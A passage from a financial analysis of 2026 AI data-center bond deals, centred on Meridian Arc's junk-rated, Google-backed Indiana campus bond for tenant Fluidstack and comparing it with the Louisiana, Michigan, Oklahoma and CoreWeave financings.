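New lenders will also want to know how long the tenant must stay. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a guide from a law firm that works on these financings, advises landlords to secure a lease that runs well past the date a large repayment is due. Rating agencies give little or no credit for extensions that the tenant can decline. Ten-year leases that began in 2027 would have about six years left in 2031. A lender who wanted full repayment within those six years would lend Meridian Arc less than one who expected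 the campus to keep its value afterwards.

Refinancing could also be cheaper than the original bond, whose coupon partly compensates investors for risks that should no longer exist by 2031. If both buildings are open and Fluidstack is paying, new lenders will not have to worry about construction. Clifford Chance says developers commonly borrow to build a data center, then replace the debt once it has a steady income.

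If Meridian Arc could not refinance, it would default even if its tenant had never missed a payment. Google's promise does not cover the principal. But the bondholders would have a claim on a working campus, and could agree to wait for repayment while the tenant kept paying rent. They would probably lose much less than in a default during construction.

### Why the bond is still junk

Fitch, one of the three large rating agencies, rated the bond BB, two steps below investment grade. Fluidstack has no credit rating, and Fitch analysts Priyanka Jain Saxena and Anubhav Arora told New Project Media that the bond's rating is based on Google's guarantee of the lease. By their account, the guarantee raised the rating, but not to investment grade.

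Most of the remaining concern is about construction. Fitch pointed out that the owners' side and the contractor have limited data-center experience, the schedule is tight, and there is no guaranteed maximum price. Moody's noted two $100 million completion guarantees that protect against delays and extra costs, which together equal about 3 percent of the project's budget. S&P noted that Meridian Arc can recover cost overruns through the rent, up to $18 million per megawatt.

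Google's guarantee can't remove this risk. Arora told Bloomberg that investors look at whether the guarantor is Alphabet or Meta and overlook that "rent doesn't start until the project is complete", according to Deep News' *Credit Ratings for AI Data Center Bonds Show Stark Divergence*. Fitch had raised a similar concern in November 2025, when it gave a BB- rating, one step lower, to a $1.4 billion bond for Cipher Mining's data center in Texas, which also has Fluidstack as a tenant. Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025) attributes that rating to "elevated completion risk", mainly because of the timetable.

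Clifford Chance finds the same pattern across the market. A bond's rating can match the tenant's when a highly rated hyperscaler rents the campus directly, must pay from a fixed date, and remains responsible for the rent until the bond matures. When the hyperscaler's support is limited, or begins only when rent does, bondholders carry the construction risk and the rating reflects the project instead. Clifford Chance does not name Meridian Arc, but Meridian Arc's bond has an unrated tenant and no rent before completion, two of the features the firm associates with junk ratings.

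A $14 billion bond for a campus in Michigan shows how much the starting date of the rent matters. The tenant is Oracle, a software and cloud company with weaker finances than Google's. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, rated the bond BBB, which is investment grade, while the campus was unfinished. Oracle must start paying on a fixed date whether or not the buildings are ready, and it cannot leave if they are late. Google's promise leaves the risk of delay with the bondholders. The Michigan project also has a contract with a guaranteed maximum price and, during construction, a limited guarantee from the developer's parent company.

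A project can borrow heavily and still earn an investment-grade rating. In July 2026 a joint venture for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, borrowed about $12.5 billion against a project valued at $14 billion, or 89 percent of its value, almost the same proportion as in Indiana. S&P rated the bond A+ and Fitch rated it AA-, both well within investment grade, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt*. Meta is the tenant and would face a steep penalty for abandoning the lease. It is due to pay rent for 20 years from 2028, and the venture repays the debt gradually until 2048 rather than in one enormous payment after five years.

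Meta's venture nevertheless paid about 7.5 percent, more than Meridian Arc had paid in April. Meridian Arc's lower rate does not necessarily mean that investors saw it as the safer borrower, because Meta's bond lasts more than four times as long and investors had become more cautious by July.

### If the campus needed another tenant

Another risk to bondholders would remain even after the buildings opened. If Fluidstack and Google both stopped paying rent, for example because a lease had ended, Meridian Arc would have to find another tenant. Arora said the chances of finding one depend heavily on a data center's location and purpose. It helps to be in an established data-center market with low latency to large cities, meaning that data travels between the computers and their users with little delay.

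Low latency matters for services that must respond immediately to many people. It matters much less for training AI models, when computers work together for weeks or months with no users waiting for answers. Developers can therefore put training centers in remote places with enough land and electricity. The Indiana site is in a rural county, near the coal-fired Merom power station. Arora thinks remote facilities that serve only AI training are harder to rent to someone else if demand weakens.

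A finished 430-megawatt campus might have found a new tenant quickly in 2026, when investors were competing for land with access to power and Mint described computing capacity as a key constraint on AI's growth. But bondholders are most likely to need a replacement tenant in a downturn, when the few companies that could use so much capacity may also be cutting back. Some of those companies build their own data centers. Meridian Arc might have to divide the campus among smaller tenants, accept a lower rent, or pay to adapt the buildings for other uses.

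The same doubt could affect the refinancing in 2031, even if Fluidstack were still paying on time. New lenders would have to estimate what the campus would be worth after the lease ended. If they thought it would be hard to rent again, they would lend against little more than the remaining years of rent, and Meridian Arc's owners might have to make up the difference with their own money.

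## Land, power and construction at the Indiana site

Until the first hall opens, the bondholders' collateral is mostly a building site in New Lebanon, near Indiana's western edge. Their repayment depends on the owners finishing the 430-megawatt campus on time and getting enough electricity to it.

### One plot in a $65 billion park

The campus is part of Heartland Industrial Park, a 1,000-acre development by Potentia. Riley (2026) reported in *Official confirms location of $65-billion industrial park in Sullivan County* that the park lies between a county road and the coal-fired Merom plant. Potentia's founder, Richard McCrea, began looking at the county in 2021, and the company says the park could eventually supply 2.1 gigawatts.

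Potentia says tenants and partners will invest a total of $65 billion by 2030, although WIBC's *One of Indiana's Largest* wrongly describes the sum as the company's own investment. The Indiana campus is budgeted at $6.2 billion, less than a tenth of that total, but would need about a quarter of the park's power. The $65 billion probably includes the tenants' computers, which the bond does not pay for.

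Potentia's role on the 140 acres is less clear. New Project Media could not establish whether the company would stay involved after the bond sale. Mintz, Potentia's law firm, lists a "subsequent sale" in its work on the park, which fits Latham & Watkins's account that Meridian Arc is buying the land. But Baxtel, an online directory of data centers, says in its Fluidstack entry that Potentia leases out the site. The law firm that worked on the purchase is the better authority. The difference matters to bondholders because a claim on land is worth more than a claim on a lease that a landlord could end.

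Baxtel also lists Fluidstack's own lease as 15 years, though the law firms did not announce its length. If Baxtel is right, about eleven years of rent would remain when the bond matures in 2031, rather than the six left on a ten-year lease, and refinancing would be easier.

### Electricity from two cooperatives

The project has an agreement for power capacity with WIN Energy, the local electric cooperative, and Hoosier Energy, a wholesale supplier owned by 17 local cooperatives. Cooperatives do not have to file such agreements with Indiana's utility regulator, so the price and terms are private. The cooperatives' elected boards also set their rates, as Hoosier's president, Donna Walker (2026), told the regulator in May.

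The campus will be a very large customer for them. According to the research group Epoch AI, AI data centers need 20 to 50 percent more power than their computers alone, because of cooling and other equipment. The Indiana campus would therefore need 516 to 645 megawatts. Hoosier's highest recorded demand, across its whole system, is 1,828 megawatts.

Hoosier Energy has special rules for any customer above 50 megawatts, set out in *Data centers affordability in focus at annual meeting* (2026). The customer pays for all the studies and power lines it needs, pays in advance for anything Hoosier commits to on its behalf, and gets a bill every seven days. It also has to find its own capacity, which is a power plant owner's commitment to have the plant available when demand peaks. Buyers pay for capacity separately from electricity.

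The neighboring Merom plant, which can generate about a gigawatt, is an obvious possible source of power. Its former owner, Hoosier Energy, planned to close it in 2023 and expected that to save $700 million over two decades, according to Latitude Media's *Amazon and Google are paying a premium for coal capacity in Indiana*. Instead, Hoosier transferred the plant to Hallador Energy, which took on some of the future closure and cleanup costs in return.

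Three weeks before the bond sale, Hallador Energy (2026) sold nearly all of its remaining capacity through the summer of 2028 to a utility it did not name, at about double the price in its existing contracts. Some of this capacity may reach the campus through a utility. But being next to a power station does not entitle a data center to its output, and outsiders cannot check how much capacity the Indiana project has secured or for how long.

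Competition for power in the area is growing. Developers asked Hoosier's member cooperatives about projects needing 594 megawatts in 2020 and 20,930 megawatts in 2025, more than eleven times Hoosier's record demand. Developers often propose one project in several places, so most of that demand will never arrive. Inside INdiana Business' *Invenergy begins construction on Sullivan County power plant* (2026) reports that work has started on a 918-megawatt gas plant in the county, too late to help a hall that should open in July 2027.

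Potentia has also designed the park to run without the conventional diesel generators that most data centers keep for blackouts. This reduces pollution and probably suits AI training, since a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage. But unless the buildings have some other backup, the design could make Fluidstack harder to replace, because a tenant that serves hospitals or banks would be less tolerant of outages.

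### The contractor and the schedule

The contractor whose limited experience Fitch pointed out is Arco. Its timetable allows 9.5 months to reach "floor access" in the first hall of one building and 10.5 months in the other. Floor access normally means the tenant can enter and start installing its computers. If these periods began at the bond sale, the shorter one would end in early February 2027, about five months before the first hall (65 megawatts) is due to start up.

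Arco, the contractor, has not guaranteed a maximum price, which would have required it to pay any costs above an agreed ceiling. Meridian Arc therefore pays if transformers or electricians cost more than planned. Contractors are usually reluctant to guarantee a price before the design is complete, and the project's tight schedule may not have allowed time to wait.

The schedule and the open price also affect each other. Each month of delay costs Meridian Arc about $30 million in interest, so it would make sense to spend up to that much on overtime or faster deliveries to save a month. The project could therefore open on time and still go well over budget.

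### Who pays if costs rise

The first protection against cost overruns is the contingency, money budgeted for unforeseen costs. The second is the owners' two $100 million completion guarantees, and the third is the yield-on-cost lease, which passes overruns on to Fluidstack.

New Project Media's report doesn't make clear whether S&P's limit of $18 million per megawatt applies to the total cost of the campus or only to the overrun, and the two readings give very different results.

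The budget of $6.2 billion works out at $14.4 million per megawatt. The rent rises with costs up to a limit of $7.7 billion, which almost certainly applies to the total cost of the campus. That would leave room for about $1.5 billion of overruns, or a quarter of the budget. If the limit applied to the overrun alone, Meridian Arc could spend $7.7 billion on top of the original $6.2 billion and charge rent on all of it. Google, which guarantees the rent, would hardly have agreed to that.

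Even a recoverable overrun causes a cash problem, because Meridian Arc must pay the bills during construction and collects the extra rent later. If the campus costs $300 million more than planned and the lease yield is 9 percent, rent rises by $27 million a year. Meridian Arc will have collected at most about $100 million of extra rent by the time the bond matures, but it must pay the contractor the full $300 million before the campus is finished. The guarantees could supply $200 million of that, and the rest would have to come from the contingency or new money.

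The higher rent helps in 2031 because a campus that earns more can support a larger loan, but only if Fluidstack can pay the increase or Google's guarantee covers it. The companies have not disclosed whether the guarantee grows with the rent.

### What a six-month delay would cost

If the first hall opened in January 2028 instead of July 2027, the interest Meridian Arc owes before collecting any rent would rise by $178 million, from $445 million to $623 million.

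The company would pay first from its debt reserves. Their size is not public, but they presumably cover at least the planned 15 months. Once they ran out, the company would have to use money that it may also need for construction.

| Source of money | Amount | Interest it would cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt reserves | Not public | Probably at least the first 15 months | May run out soon after the planned opening |
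| Contingency | Not public | Unknown | Also has to pay for cost overruns |
| Next Frontier's completion guarantee | $100 million | 3.4 months | Also has to pay for cost overruns |
| Fluidstack's completion guarantee | $100 million | 3.4 months | Worth little if Fluidstack is in trouble |

If the guarantees can be used for interest, the two together would cover a six-month delay with $22 million to spare. That would leave very little for the delay's other costs, such as keeping workers and equipment on the site for six more months. The owners' $505 million would not help, because it is already in the budget.

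The shortfall would continue after the first hall opened, because its 65 megawatts are only 15 percent of the campus. If Fluidstack starts paying for each hall as it opens, and the lease yield is again 9 percent, the first hall would bring in about $84 million a year, against $356 million of interest. Rent would not cover the interest until about 275 megawatts were open. In that case, the reserves would have to last well past July 2027 even if construction went to plan, and a delay to the later halls could be as expensive as a delay to the first.

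If the reserves and guarantees ran out, the owners would still have a strong reason to put in more money, because they would lose their whole investment if the bondholders took over an unfinished campus. They would have less reason to do so if the delay were long enough to let the tenant leave, as some data-center leases allow.

### Support and opposition in Sullivan County

The county's commissioners backed the park on 30 March 2026, when they signed an agreement with Heartland on roads and community payments. Indiana Public Media's *$65 billion industrial park coming to Sullivan County* (2026) reports that the developer promised $50 million for county infrastructure and $4.5 million for local nonprofits. The infrastructure money comes to nearly $2,400 for each of the county's roughly 21,000 residents. Commissioner Robert Davis said the project would give residents "a real shot at better-paying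 jobs". The agreement is not a building permit, and Indiana Public Media did not report on permits.

Most of the jobs will be temporary, because a data center needs few people once it is running. The first phase of the park should create about 750 construction jobs and 125 permanent ones, and the second should add 2,000 construction jobs and 325 permanent ones. Potentia puts the permanent total slightly higher, at 500 or more. The county has roughly 4,125 jobs, so even the first phase would be noticeable.

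Potentia says it has neither sought nor received tax abatements, which are temporary cuts in property tax, so the county should be able to tax the park's full value from the start. Data centers in Indiana can also get relief from the state's sales tax, and Inside INdiana Business' *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026) puts the total since 2019 at $825 million. Potentia's statement does not rule out a claim for this relief by Fluidstack or another company that buys equipment for the campus. At Indiana's 7 percent rate, an exemption would save $70 million on every $1 billion of computers, which is more than the total Potentia has promised to the county and its nonprofits.

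Residents have mostly worried about electricity and water. At public meetings in the spring, some said the data center could strain the grid and use up groundwater that farmers depend on, according to 92.7 The Rock's *Residents Of Sullivan Concerned About Data Center*. They also asked for more openness from the developers.

Potentia says it will pay for all the power infrastructure the park needs, and that WIN Energy has confirmed that the project will not raise household rates. Hoosier's rules for large customers support this promise on direct costs, but they can't stop data centers across the region from bidding up the price of capacity, which Hoosier's members may also have to buy. Hallador's sale at double its earlier prices shows how quickly the price can rise.

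Potentia's answer to concerns about water use is a closed-loop system, which recirculates water through the cooling equipment instead of constantly drawing more. This can use far less water than evaporative cooling, but Potentia's announcement included no estimate in gallons, so farmers can't compare the site's use with their own.

Fluidstack held an open house on 5 August at the Merom Camp and Retreat Center, one of the nonprofits to which Potentia had promised money. Gastineau (2026) reported in *Some questions answered but not all during open house* that concerned residents came to question officials but did not get all the answers they wanted.

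Riley (2026), in *Open house for Sullivan County data center to be held on Wednesday*, still called Fluidstack's data center "proposed", although Potentia had been describing the park as under construction for months. Potentia's early work was on the land and shared infrastructure, not the two buildings. Baxtel now lists Fluidstack's site as under construction. Hallador Energy has also told investors that a large data center project has broken ground next to its property and that another is at an early stage on the other side of the Merom plant. It did not name either project or say how far the work had progressed.

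## Other bonds for Fluidstack sites: Louisiana and Oklahoma

Eleven days after the Indiana sale, Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI, sold an investment-grade bond to build a data center at its River Bend campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. As in Indiana, the tenant is Fluidstack, with Google's support. Its 15-year lease is worth roughly $7 billion, according to AllMind's *Hut 8 project sells bonds to fund Google-backed data center*, an automated news summary.

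Hut 8's subsidiary, Hut 8 DC, sold $3.25 billion of senior secured bonds that pay 6.192 percent a year and are due in 2042. A coupon with three decimal places usually means a bond was sold at par, so the yield was probably the same. Hut 8 (2026) announced ratings of BBB- from both S&P and Fitch, which is the lowest investment-grade rating and two steps above Fitch's BB for Indiana. S&P gave the bonds a positive outlook, which means an upgrade is more likely than a downgrade.

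Hut 8 DC, the Louisiana borrower, borrowed $13.27 million per megawatt and Meridian Arc, the Indiana borrower, $13.26 million, so lower borrowing per megawatt does not explain Hut 8 DC's better rating. Both figures are based on critical IT capacity, which Cahill (2026), which worked on both sales, gives as 245 megawatts for the Louisiana site and 430 for the Indiana site.

Hut 8 also took about $184 million of the bond out at the closing as repayment for part of what it had already invested in its project, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Hut 8*. Meridian Arc's owners, by contrast, were putting $505 million in. It is not clear from these announcements how much of its own money Hut 8 left in the project, but the rating agencies evidently found enough protection elsewhere.

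### A bond that the rent can repay

Much of that protection comes from the repayment schedule. Hut 8 DC pays interest from November 2026, starts repaying principal on 15 May 2028 and makes its last payment on 15 November 2042, according to Market Inference's *Hut 8 Secures $3.25 Billion for River Bend Data Center* (2026). The bond is "fully amortizing", so the installments repay all of the debt, with no large sum due at the end.

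The exact installments are not public, but a level schedule gives an idea of their size. If Hut 8 DC made 30 equal half-yearly payments covering both interest and principal, each would be, in millions of dollars:

3,250 × 0.03096 / (1 − 1.03096⁻³⁰) ≈ 168

That comes to $336 million a year. The lease brings in an average of about $467 million a year, 1.4 times as much, before any running costs Hut 8 has to bear. The repayments last fourteen and a half years and the lease lasts fifteen, so Hut 8 DC should be able to repay the debt from this one lease, an arrangement Clifford Chance describes as common. Meridian Arc, by contrast, will need new lenders in 2031.

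On the level schedule, the average dollar of principal in Louisiana stays outstanding for about ten years, at least twice as long as in Indiana. Lenders normally want a higher rate for a longer wait, yet Hut 8 DC paid 0.06 percentage points less than Meridian Arc. On $3.25 billion, that difference saves less than $2 million a year. Hut 8 DC benefits more from having fixed its interest rate for 16 years, compared with only five for Meridian Arc.

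An investment-grade rating also gives a borrower access to a bigger market. The US junk bond market is worth about $1.5 trillion, less than a fifth the size of the investment-grade market, according to Barbuscia's *Juicy yields pull junk bond 'tourists' towards high-grade AI debt*. Many insurers and pension funds, which often want to lend for 15 years or more, can buy few or no junk bonds.

### A capped price for the building

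Hut 8 also has stronger protection against construction cost overruns than Meridian Arc, which has no cap on these costs in Indiana. Hut 8's design-build agreement makes Jacobs, a large engineering company, responsible for both design and construction, and sets a guaranteed maximum price. Such a cap normally excludes changes that the owner requests. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated the agreement for Hut 8, calls it a key part of getting the investment-grade rating. The firm has an interest in promoting its own work, but Clifford Chance also lists the guaranteed maximum price among the deal's main features.

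Even with a capped price and full repayment, the Louisiana bond is rated far below Google. Clifford Chance groups it with bonds whose rent is paid or guaranteed by an investment-grade company, but whose ratings are lower because of project risks. For instance, the building still has to be finished.

Hut 8's next bond gives a rough idea of how much more investors value a hyperscaler as a tenant than as a guarantor. About six weeks later, Hut 8 financed its Beacon Point campus in Texas with the same full repayment and a guaranteed maximum price, but an investment-grade hyperscaler rents that campus directly. Moody's rated the bond Baa2, one step higher than Louisiana's, and investors accepted about 20 basis points less interest. On a bond the size of Louisiana's, that difference would save $6.5 million a year.

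Clifford Chance cautions against attributing all of those 20 basis points to the tenant, since the market had moved and the construction protections differed. The rating gap is even harder to interpret because different agencies rated the two bonds. Still, judging by Beacon Point, replacing Google's guarantee with a direct lease seems to have been worth much less than the difference between a junk rating and an investment-grade one.

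### Citigroup's comparison of Google's guarantees

Google's promises to Fluidstack's landlords also differ by project. Citigroup analysts compared three Google-backed Fluidstack projects that had together sold almost $11 billion of bonds, according to Wallstreetcn's *Major Divergence in AI Data Center Bond Credit Quality* (2026). In one, Google takes over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. In another, Google's guarantee comes with a 25 percent discount on the rent. In the third, the rent formula is linked to operating costs. Citigroup thought all three guarantees could cover the debt payments, but that the discounted and cost-linked ones offered much weaker protection.

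The discount presumably means Google would pay only three-quarters of Fluidstack's rent. In the earlier example of a $6.2 billion campus earning $558 million a year, the rent would fall to about $419 million. That would still cover the $356 million of interest, but the margin would fall from $202 million to $63 million. A new lender would also lend less against the smaller rent.

Citigroup found larger differences in the construction contracts and the tenant's right to leave. Only one of the three projects had a capped construction price. In another, Fluidstack and Google could both leave if construction ran more than six months late. If they did, the bondholders would have an unfinished building, no tenant and no claim on Google for future rent.

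Louisiana is the project with the full guarantee and the capped price. It gives the tenant no right to leave, and it was the only one of the three with an investment-grade rating. Its owner, contractor and repayment schedule also differ from Indiana's, so the two-step gap between their Fitch ratings can't be attributed to the guarantee alone.

### Which description fits Indiana?

Wallstreetcn does not name the other two projects, but Indiana is almost certainly one of them. Without Indiana, the three largest bonds already described for Fluidstack's sites (Louisiana, Lake Mariner and Cipher Mining's site in Texas) total only $7.85 billion. The Indiana and Louisiana bonds total $8.95 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for one more project.

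The cost-linked description matches the Indiana lease better. S&P says the rent there rises with the cost of the campus, and neither S&P nor Fitch mentions a 25 percent discount in its published comments. But Indiana's formula depends on development costs, whereas Wallstreetcn and Deep News both describe a link to operating costs. The two articles are so similar that they probably share a source, and one mistranslated word could explain the mismatch. Citigroup may also have been describing another project.

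It is unclear from the rating reports whether Fluidstack can leave Indiana after a six-month delay. Fitch found that the project has no guaranteed maximum price, which rules out only the Louisiana description. Citigroup's exit clause could apply to Indiana or to the unnamed third project.

If it does belong to Indiana, and the six months run from the planned opening of the first hall in July 2027, Fluidstack and Google could leave from January 2028. A five-month delay would cost Meridian Arc about $148 million in interest, but with a seven-month delay it could lose the tenant and the guarantor. The owners would then have a strong reason to spend heavily to finish before the deadline, and the tenant could threaten to leave unless they lowered the rent.

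Investors may not have paid much attention to such clauses. Goldman Sachs analysts noted that most data-center project bonds had similar borrowing costs and that their prices moved together, despite different contracts. The small gap between the Indiana and Louisiana coupons looks like an example, although the bonds' different maturities make it less striking. The analysts expected yields to diverge as investors learned which protections mattered.

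### Oracle's promise to pay from a fixed date

Wallstreetcn reports that Fitch gave the deal for the Michigan campus leased by Oracle its highest score in this sector up to then because Oracle's rent starts on a fixed date. The deal earned that score even though Oracle had the weakest finances of the five big cloud companies. Fitch rated Meta's El Paso bond AA- in the same month, so the Michigan deal either held the record briefly or set it in a narrower category than the report suggests.

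Investors bought the Michigan, Indiana and Louisiana bonds within the same two weeks, so the three can be compared with little adjustment for changes in the market.

| | Indiana | Louisiana | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of sale (April 2026) | 16 April | 27 April | 24 April |
| Amount | $5.7 billion | $3.25 billion | $14 billion |
| Coupon | 6.25% | 6.192% | 7.5% |
| Maturity | 2031 | 2042 | 2045 |
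| Rating | BB (Fitch) | BBB- (S&P and Fitch) | BBB (KBRA) |
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Fluidstack | Oracle |
| Company supporting the rent | Google | Google | Oracle |
| Maximum construction price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tenant may leave if construction is late | Not public | No | No |

The Michigan buildings should be finished in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. KBRA found a substantial gap between the construction timetable and the dates in the leases, so the builders can fall somewhat behind before Oracle has to pay for space it can't use. The budget includes about 12.4 percent for unexpected costs. Once the campus is running, Oracle pays the operating costs and maintains the buildings.

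These terms let KBRA accept a thin margin. It expected the project's income to average 1.14 times its interest and principal payments, leaving 14 cents to spare for every dollar due. A small interruption in rent would use that up, but Oracle has few rights to reduce its rent or end a lease.

This arrangement depends heavily on Oracle. S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July because of its spending on AI infrastructure, PPC Land reported. KBRA had already warned that it could downgrade the Michigan bond if Oracle's credit got worse. Indiana's bondholders have a stronger backer, but its promise starts later.

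Michigan's bonds had a higher rating than Indiana's but paid a higher interest rate. They sold at 98.75 with a 7.5 percent coupon, according to Catenaa, so their buyers earned at least 1.25 percentage points more than Indiana's. Those buyers were lending for up to 19 years to a project whose tenant was already borrowing heavily. The sale also took months of stop-and-start negotiations, according to The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026), before the investment firm Pimco bought about $10 billion of the bonds. That was about 70 percent of the deal, and a buyer willing to take that much can usually ask for a better price.

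### Zenith Arc and Jane Street

The Louisiana bonds also involve Google, but under a different contract. Zenith Arc, a data-center project in Oklahoma, could in principle show the effect of changing the company while keeping the contract similar, because its rent comes from a company other than Google. In August 2026 the project sold $2.25 billion of bonds backed by a lease with Jane Street, a trading firm that uses large amounts of computing power to buy and sell securities. Cobo's *Jane Street Lease Backs $2.25 Billion Green Data Center Bond Issuance* (2026) calls Jane Street the main tenant. Performance Golf's *Oklahoma Data Center Project Issues $2.25 Billion in Green Bonds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives the same tenant and amount.

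Neither article is a strong source. Cobo is a cryptocurrency company, and most of its article discusses data centers in general. Neither article mentions Google or gives the bond's yield, rating or maturity. Both call the debt "green", a label for bonds whose proceeds are meant for projects with environmental benefits. The label gives investors no extra claim if the tenant stops paying.

Zenith Arc has links to Coatue and Fluidstack, the two companies behind the Indiana project. Its name is also similar to Meridian Arc, and New Project Media reports that Potentia, which developed the Indiana park, has a project in Oklahoma. The two data centers may have the same owners and developer, but the names and locations are only circumstantial evidence.

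Google probably does not guarantee the rent at the Oklahoma site. In August 2026, Measured AI's *Neoclouds* counted five Fluidstack sites in the United States and found that Google had guaranteed the lease at every one. Those five are probably Lake Mariner, Abernathy, Cipher's site, River Bend and Indiana, which would make Oklahoma a sixth. Google also seems to have less reason to offer a guarantee in Oklahoma, because the computers there are for a trading firm. At several other sites, its support helps it place its own chips with Anthropic.

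Fluidstack's role matters to the bondholders. If Jane Street rents the building directly, it owes the landlord rent whatever happens to Fluidstack. If Fluidstack is the tenant and supplies computing to Jane Street, the landlord may have to collect from Fluidstack unless Jane Street has separately guaranteed the lease. Cobo and Performance Golf both describe a lease to Jane Street, which suggests that Jane Street rents directly.

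By September, investors had turned against the debt, Campbell reported in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* for The Information. Jane Street was already well known for its big cloud contracts and its investment in CoreWeave, so its name should have reassured investors who wanted a tenant that really needed computers. The August articles don't give a starting yield to measure the decline against.

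### What Google's name is worth

The Indiana bond sold easily with Google's support, while the Oklahoma bond soured within weeks, apparently without it. The difference may not be due only to Google's guarantee, because the two sales were four months apart and investors had become much more demanding in between.

In August, the data-center company QTS sold $3.9 billion of investment-grade bonds for a site in Georgia tied to Microsoft, at a yield of about 7.23 percent. Barbuscia notes that this was more than many middle-tier junk bonds paid. It was also almost a percentage point more than Meridian Arc paid in April with a junk rating and Google's support. Microsoft's credit is no weaker than Google's, so the higher yield must have come largely from market conditions, the length of the loan or the contract.

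If Zenith Arc had paid 8 percent, for example, a simple comparison with Indiana would put the value of Google's backing at 1.75 percentage points. But the gap between Indiana and QTS is more than half that size, even though both have a large technology company behind them. A better comparison would use the August yield on Indiana's bonds rather than their April coupon.

The number of new bonds was a problem for all of these borrowers. Companies had raised more than $410 billion for AI in 2026 by the time of the QTS sale. Buyers who expect a similar bond to offer a higher yield next month have little reason to pay full price now. Andrew Keches, an analyst at Barclays, told Barbuscia that investors wanted extra yield because they did not know how much more debt was coming.

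Other data-center bonds also fell in September despite strong backing. A bond for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, rated A+ when it was sold, fell to 94.4 cents on the dollar on a day when Meta's shares rose sharply, according to Protos' *Meta’s AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*. So Zenith Arc's decline doesn't prove that investors had lost confidence in Jane Street or that Google's guarantee would have prevented the decline.

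Jane Street is also a substantial company, so a comparison with Indiana would measure the difference between two backers, not the effect of having Google's backing rather than none. Jane Street's profits depend on trading, and investors may find them harder to predict 10 years ahead than Google's. But a direct Jane Street lease with rent due from a fixed date could protect bondholders better than a Google guarantee that starts only when construction ends. Which is safer depends on the terms of the Oklahoma lease.

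The Oklahoma bond therefore can't show how much Google's guarantee saves Fluidstack's landlords. But it suggests that a project linked to Fluidstack could raise billions of dollars without Google, as long as another company with its own money had promised to pay the rent.

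## CoreWeave's extra $1 billion of unsecured bonds

CoreWeave sold another $1 billion of its 9.75 percent bonds on 16 April. Only CoreWeave and some of its subsidiaries are responsible for repaying them. Buyers had to judge the whole company, including how long its customers would keep paying and how much more it would borrow.

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and turned to cloud computing two years later. It rents out computing power on Nvidia's AI chips under contracts that can last several years. At the end of September, it had more than 1.7 gigawatts of power in use, twice as much as at the start of the year (CoreWeave, 2026).

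A few large customers provide most of CoreWeave's revenue. Microsoft accounted for about 67 percent of it in 2025, according to AktienCheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* puts Meta's commitments at $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI's at about $22 billion. Anthropic and Jane Street, the trading firm behind the Oklahoma lease, both signed up in April. Jane Street promised to spend $6 billion and invested another $1 billion in CoreWeave.

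Nvidia, which is CoreWeave's main supplier and owns just under 10 percent of the company, agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell before April 2032. That commitment is probably the $6 billion contract that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, described to investors around the start of December. By then CoreWeave had given all of that contract's capacity to other customers, according to an automated report by MarketBeat. If those customers left and Nvidia paid the full $6 billion, that would equal about an eighth of CoreWeave's debt.

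### Nearly $16 billion in three weeks

CoreWeave raised money five times between the end of March and the third week of April. In The Information's timeline, CoreWeave closed an $8.5 billion loan backed by its Nvidia chips on 31 March. On 9 April, Meta added $21 billion to an existing $14 billion contract, and CoreWeave immediately began selling junk bonds and convertible notes to help pay for the computers it would need. Jane Street's $1 billion also came during this period.

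CoreWeave (2026) planned to sell $1.25 billion of the junk bonds but found enough buyers for $1.75 billion. It sold them at par, with a coupon of 9.75 percent and a maturity date of 1 October 2031.

CoreWeave also sold $3.5 billion of convertible notes, due in October 2032, with a coupon of 1.75 percent (CoreWeave, 2026). Each $1,000 note converts into 8.3612 shares, or $119.60 per share, which is 30 percent above the price on 9 April. Investors gave up interest for the chance to profit if the shares rose past that level. At 9.75 percent, interest on the $3.5 billion would cost CoreWeave $341 million a year instead of $61 million.

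The low coupon now looks like a worse deal for investors. CoreWeave's shares closed at about $44 in November, so they would have to rise to 2.7 times that price before conversion was worthwhile. If they never do, CoreWeave will have to repay the $3.5 billion in cash, a year after the 9.75 percent bond matures. The convertible notes are also senior and unsecured, so their holders would rank equally with the bondholders in a bankruptcy.

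### Reopening a bond at 102

Investors wanted more, and on 16 April CoreWeave sold another $1 billion of the 9.75 percent bond, which is called reopening it. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the old and new bonds form a single class, which brought the total to $2.75 billion.

A reopening is quick because the contract already exists and investors have just studied it. CoreWeave did not hold a road show, the round of presentations where a borrower usually pitches its bond. The market price of the first $1.75 billion gave both sides a starting point for the new price. Investors also generally find one large bond easier to trade than two small ones.

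Fund managers also had reason to buy quickly. Janus Henderson, an investment firm that had bought CoreWeave's debt early, estimated that AI-related bonds had grown from 0.8 percent of the US junk bond market to 2.3 percent since January. Funds measure their results against that market, so a manager who owned no AI debt was making a larger bet against AI debt every month.

Because the new bonds had to carry the old coupon, the price was the only term that could reflect the extra demand. With about eleven half-years to maturity and $4.875 of interest per $100 in each, the yield at 102 comes from this equation:

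102 = 4.875/1.0464 + 4.875/1.0464² + … + 104.875/1.0464¹¹

The rate is 4.64 percent per half-year, or about 9.3 percent a year. Using the exact payment dates gives the same result. CoreWeave borrowed at a rate almost half a percentage point lower than a week earlier and received an extra $20 million upfront. It still pays $97.5 million a year in interest on the new $1 billion.

Meridian Arc, whose bond was secured on the Indiana campus, borrowed at 6.25 percent on the same day, three percentage points less.

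### Behind the lenders who hold the chips

CoreWeave has already pledged many of its best assets to other lenders. It often pays for chips with a delayed-draw term loan, which the borrower draws in stages as it buys equipment. A subsidiary owns the chips and holds the customer contract they are used to fulfil, and the lenders have a claim on both. The customer's payments go towards that loan first. CoreWeave, the parent company that issued the 9.75 percent bond, can use only what remains.

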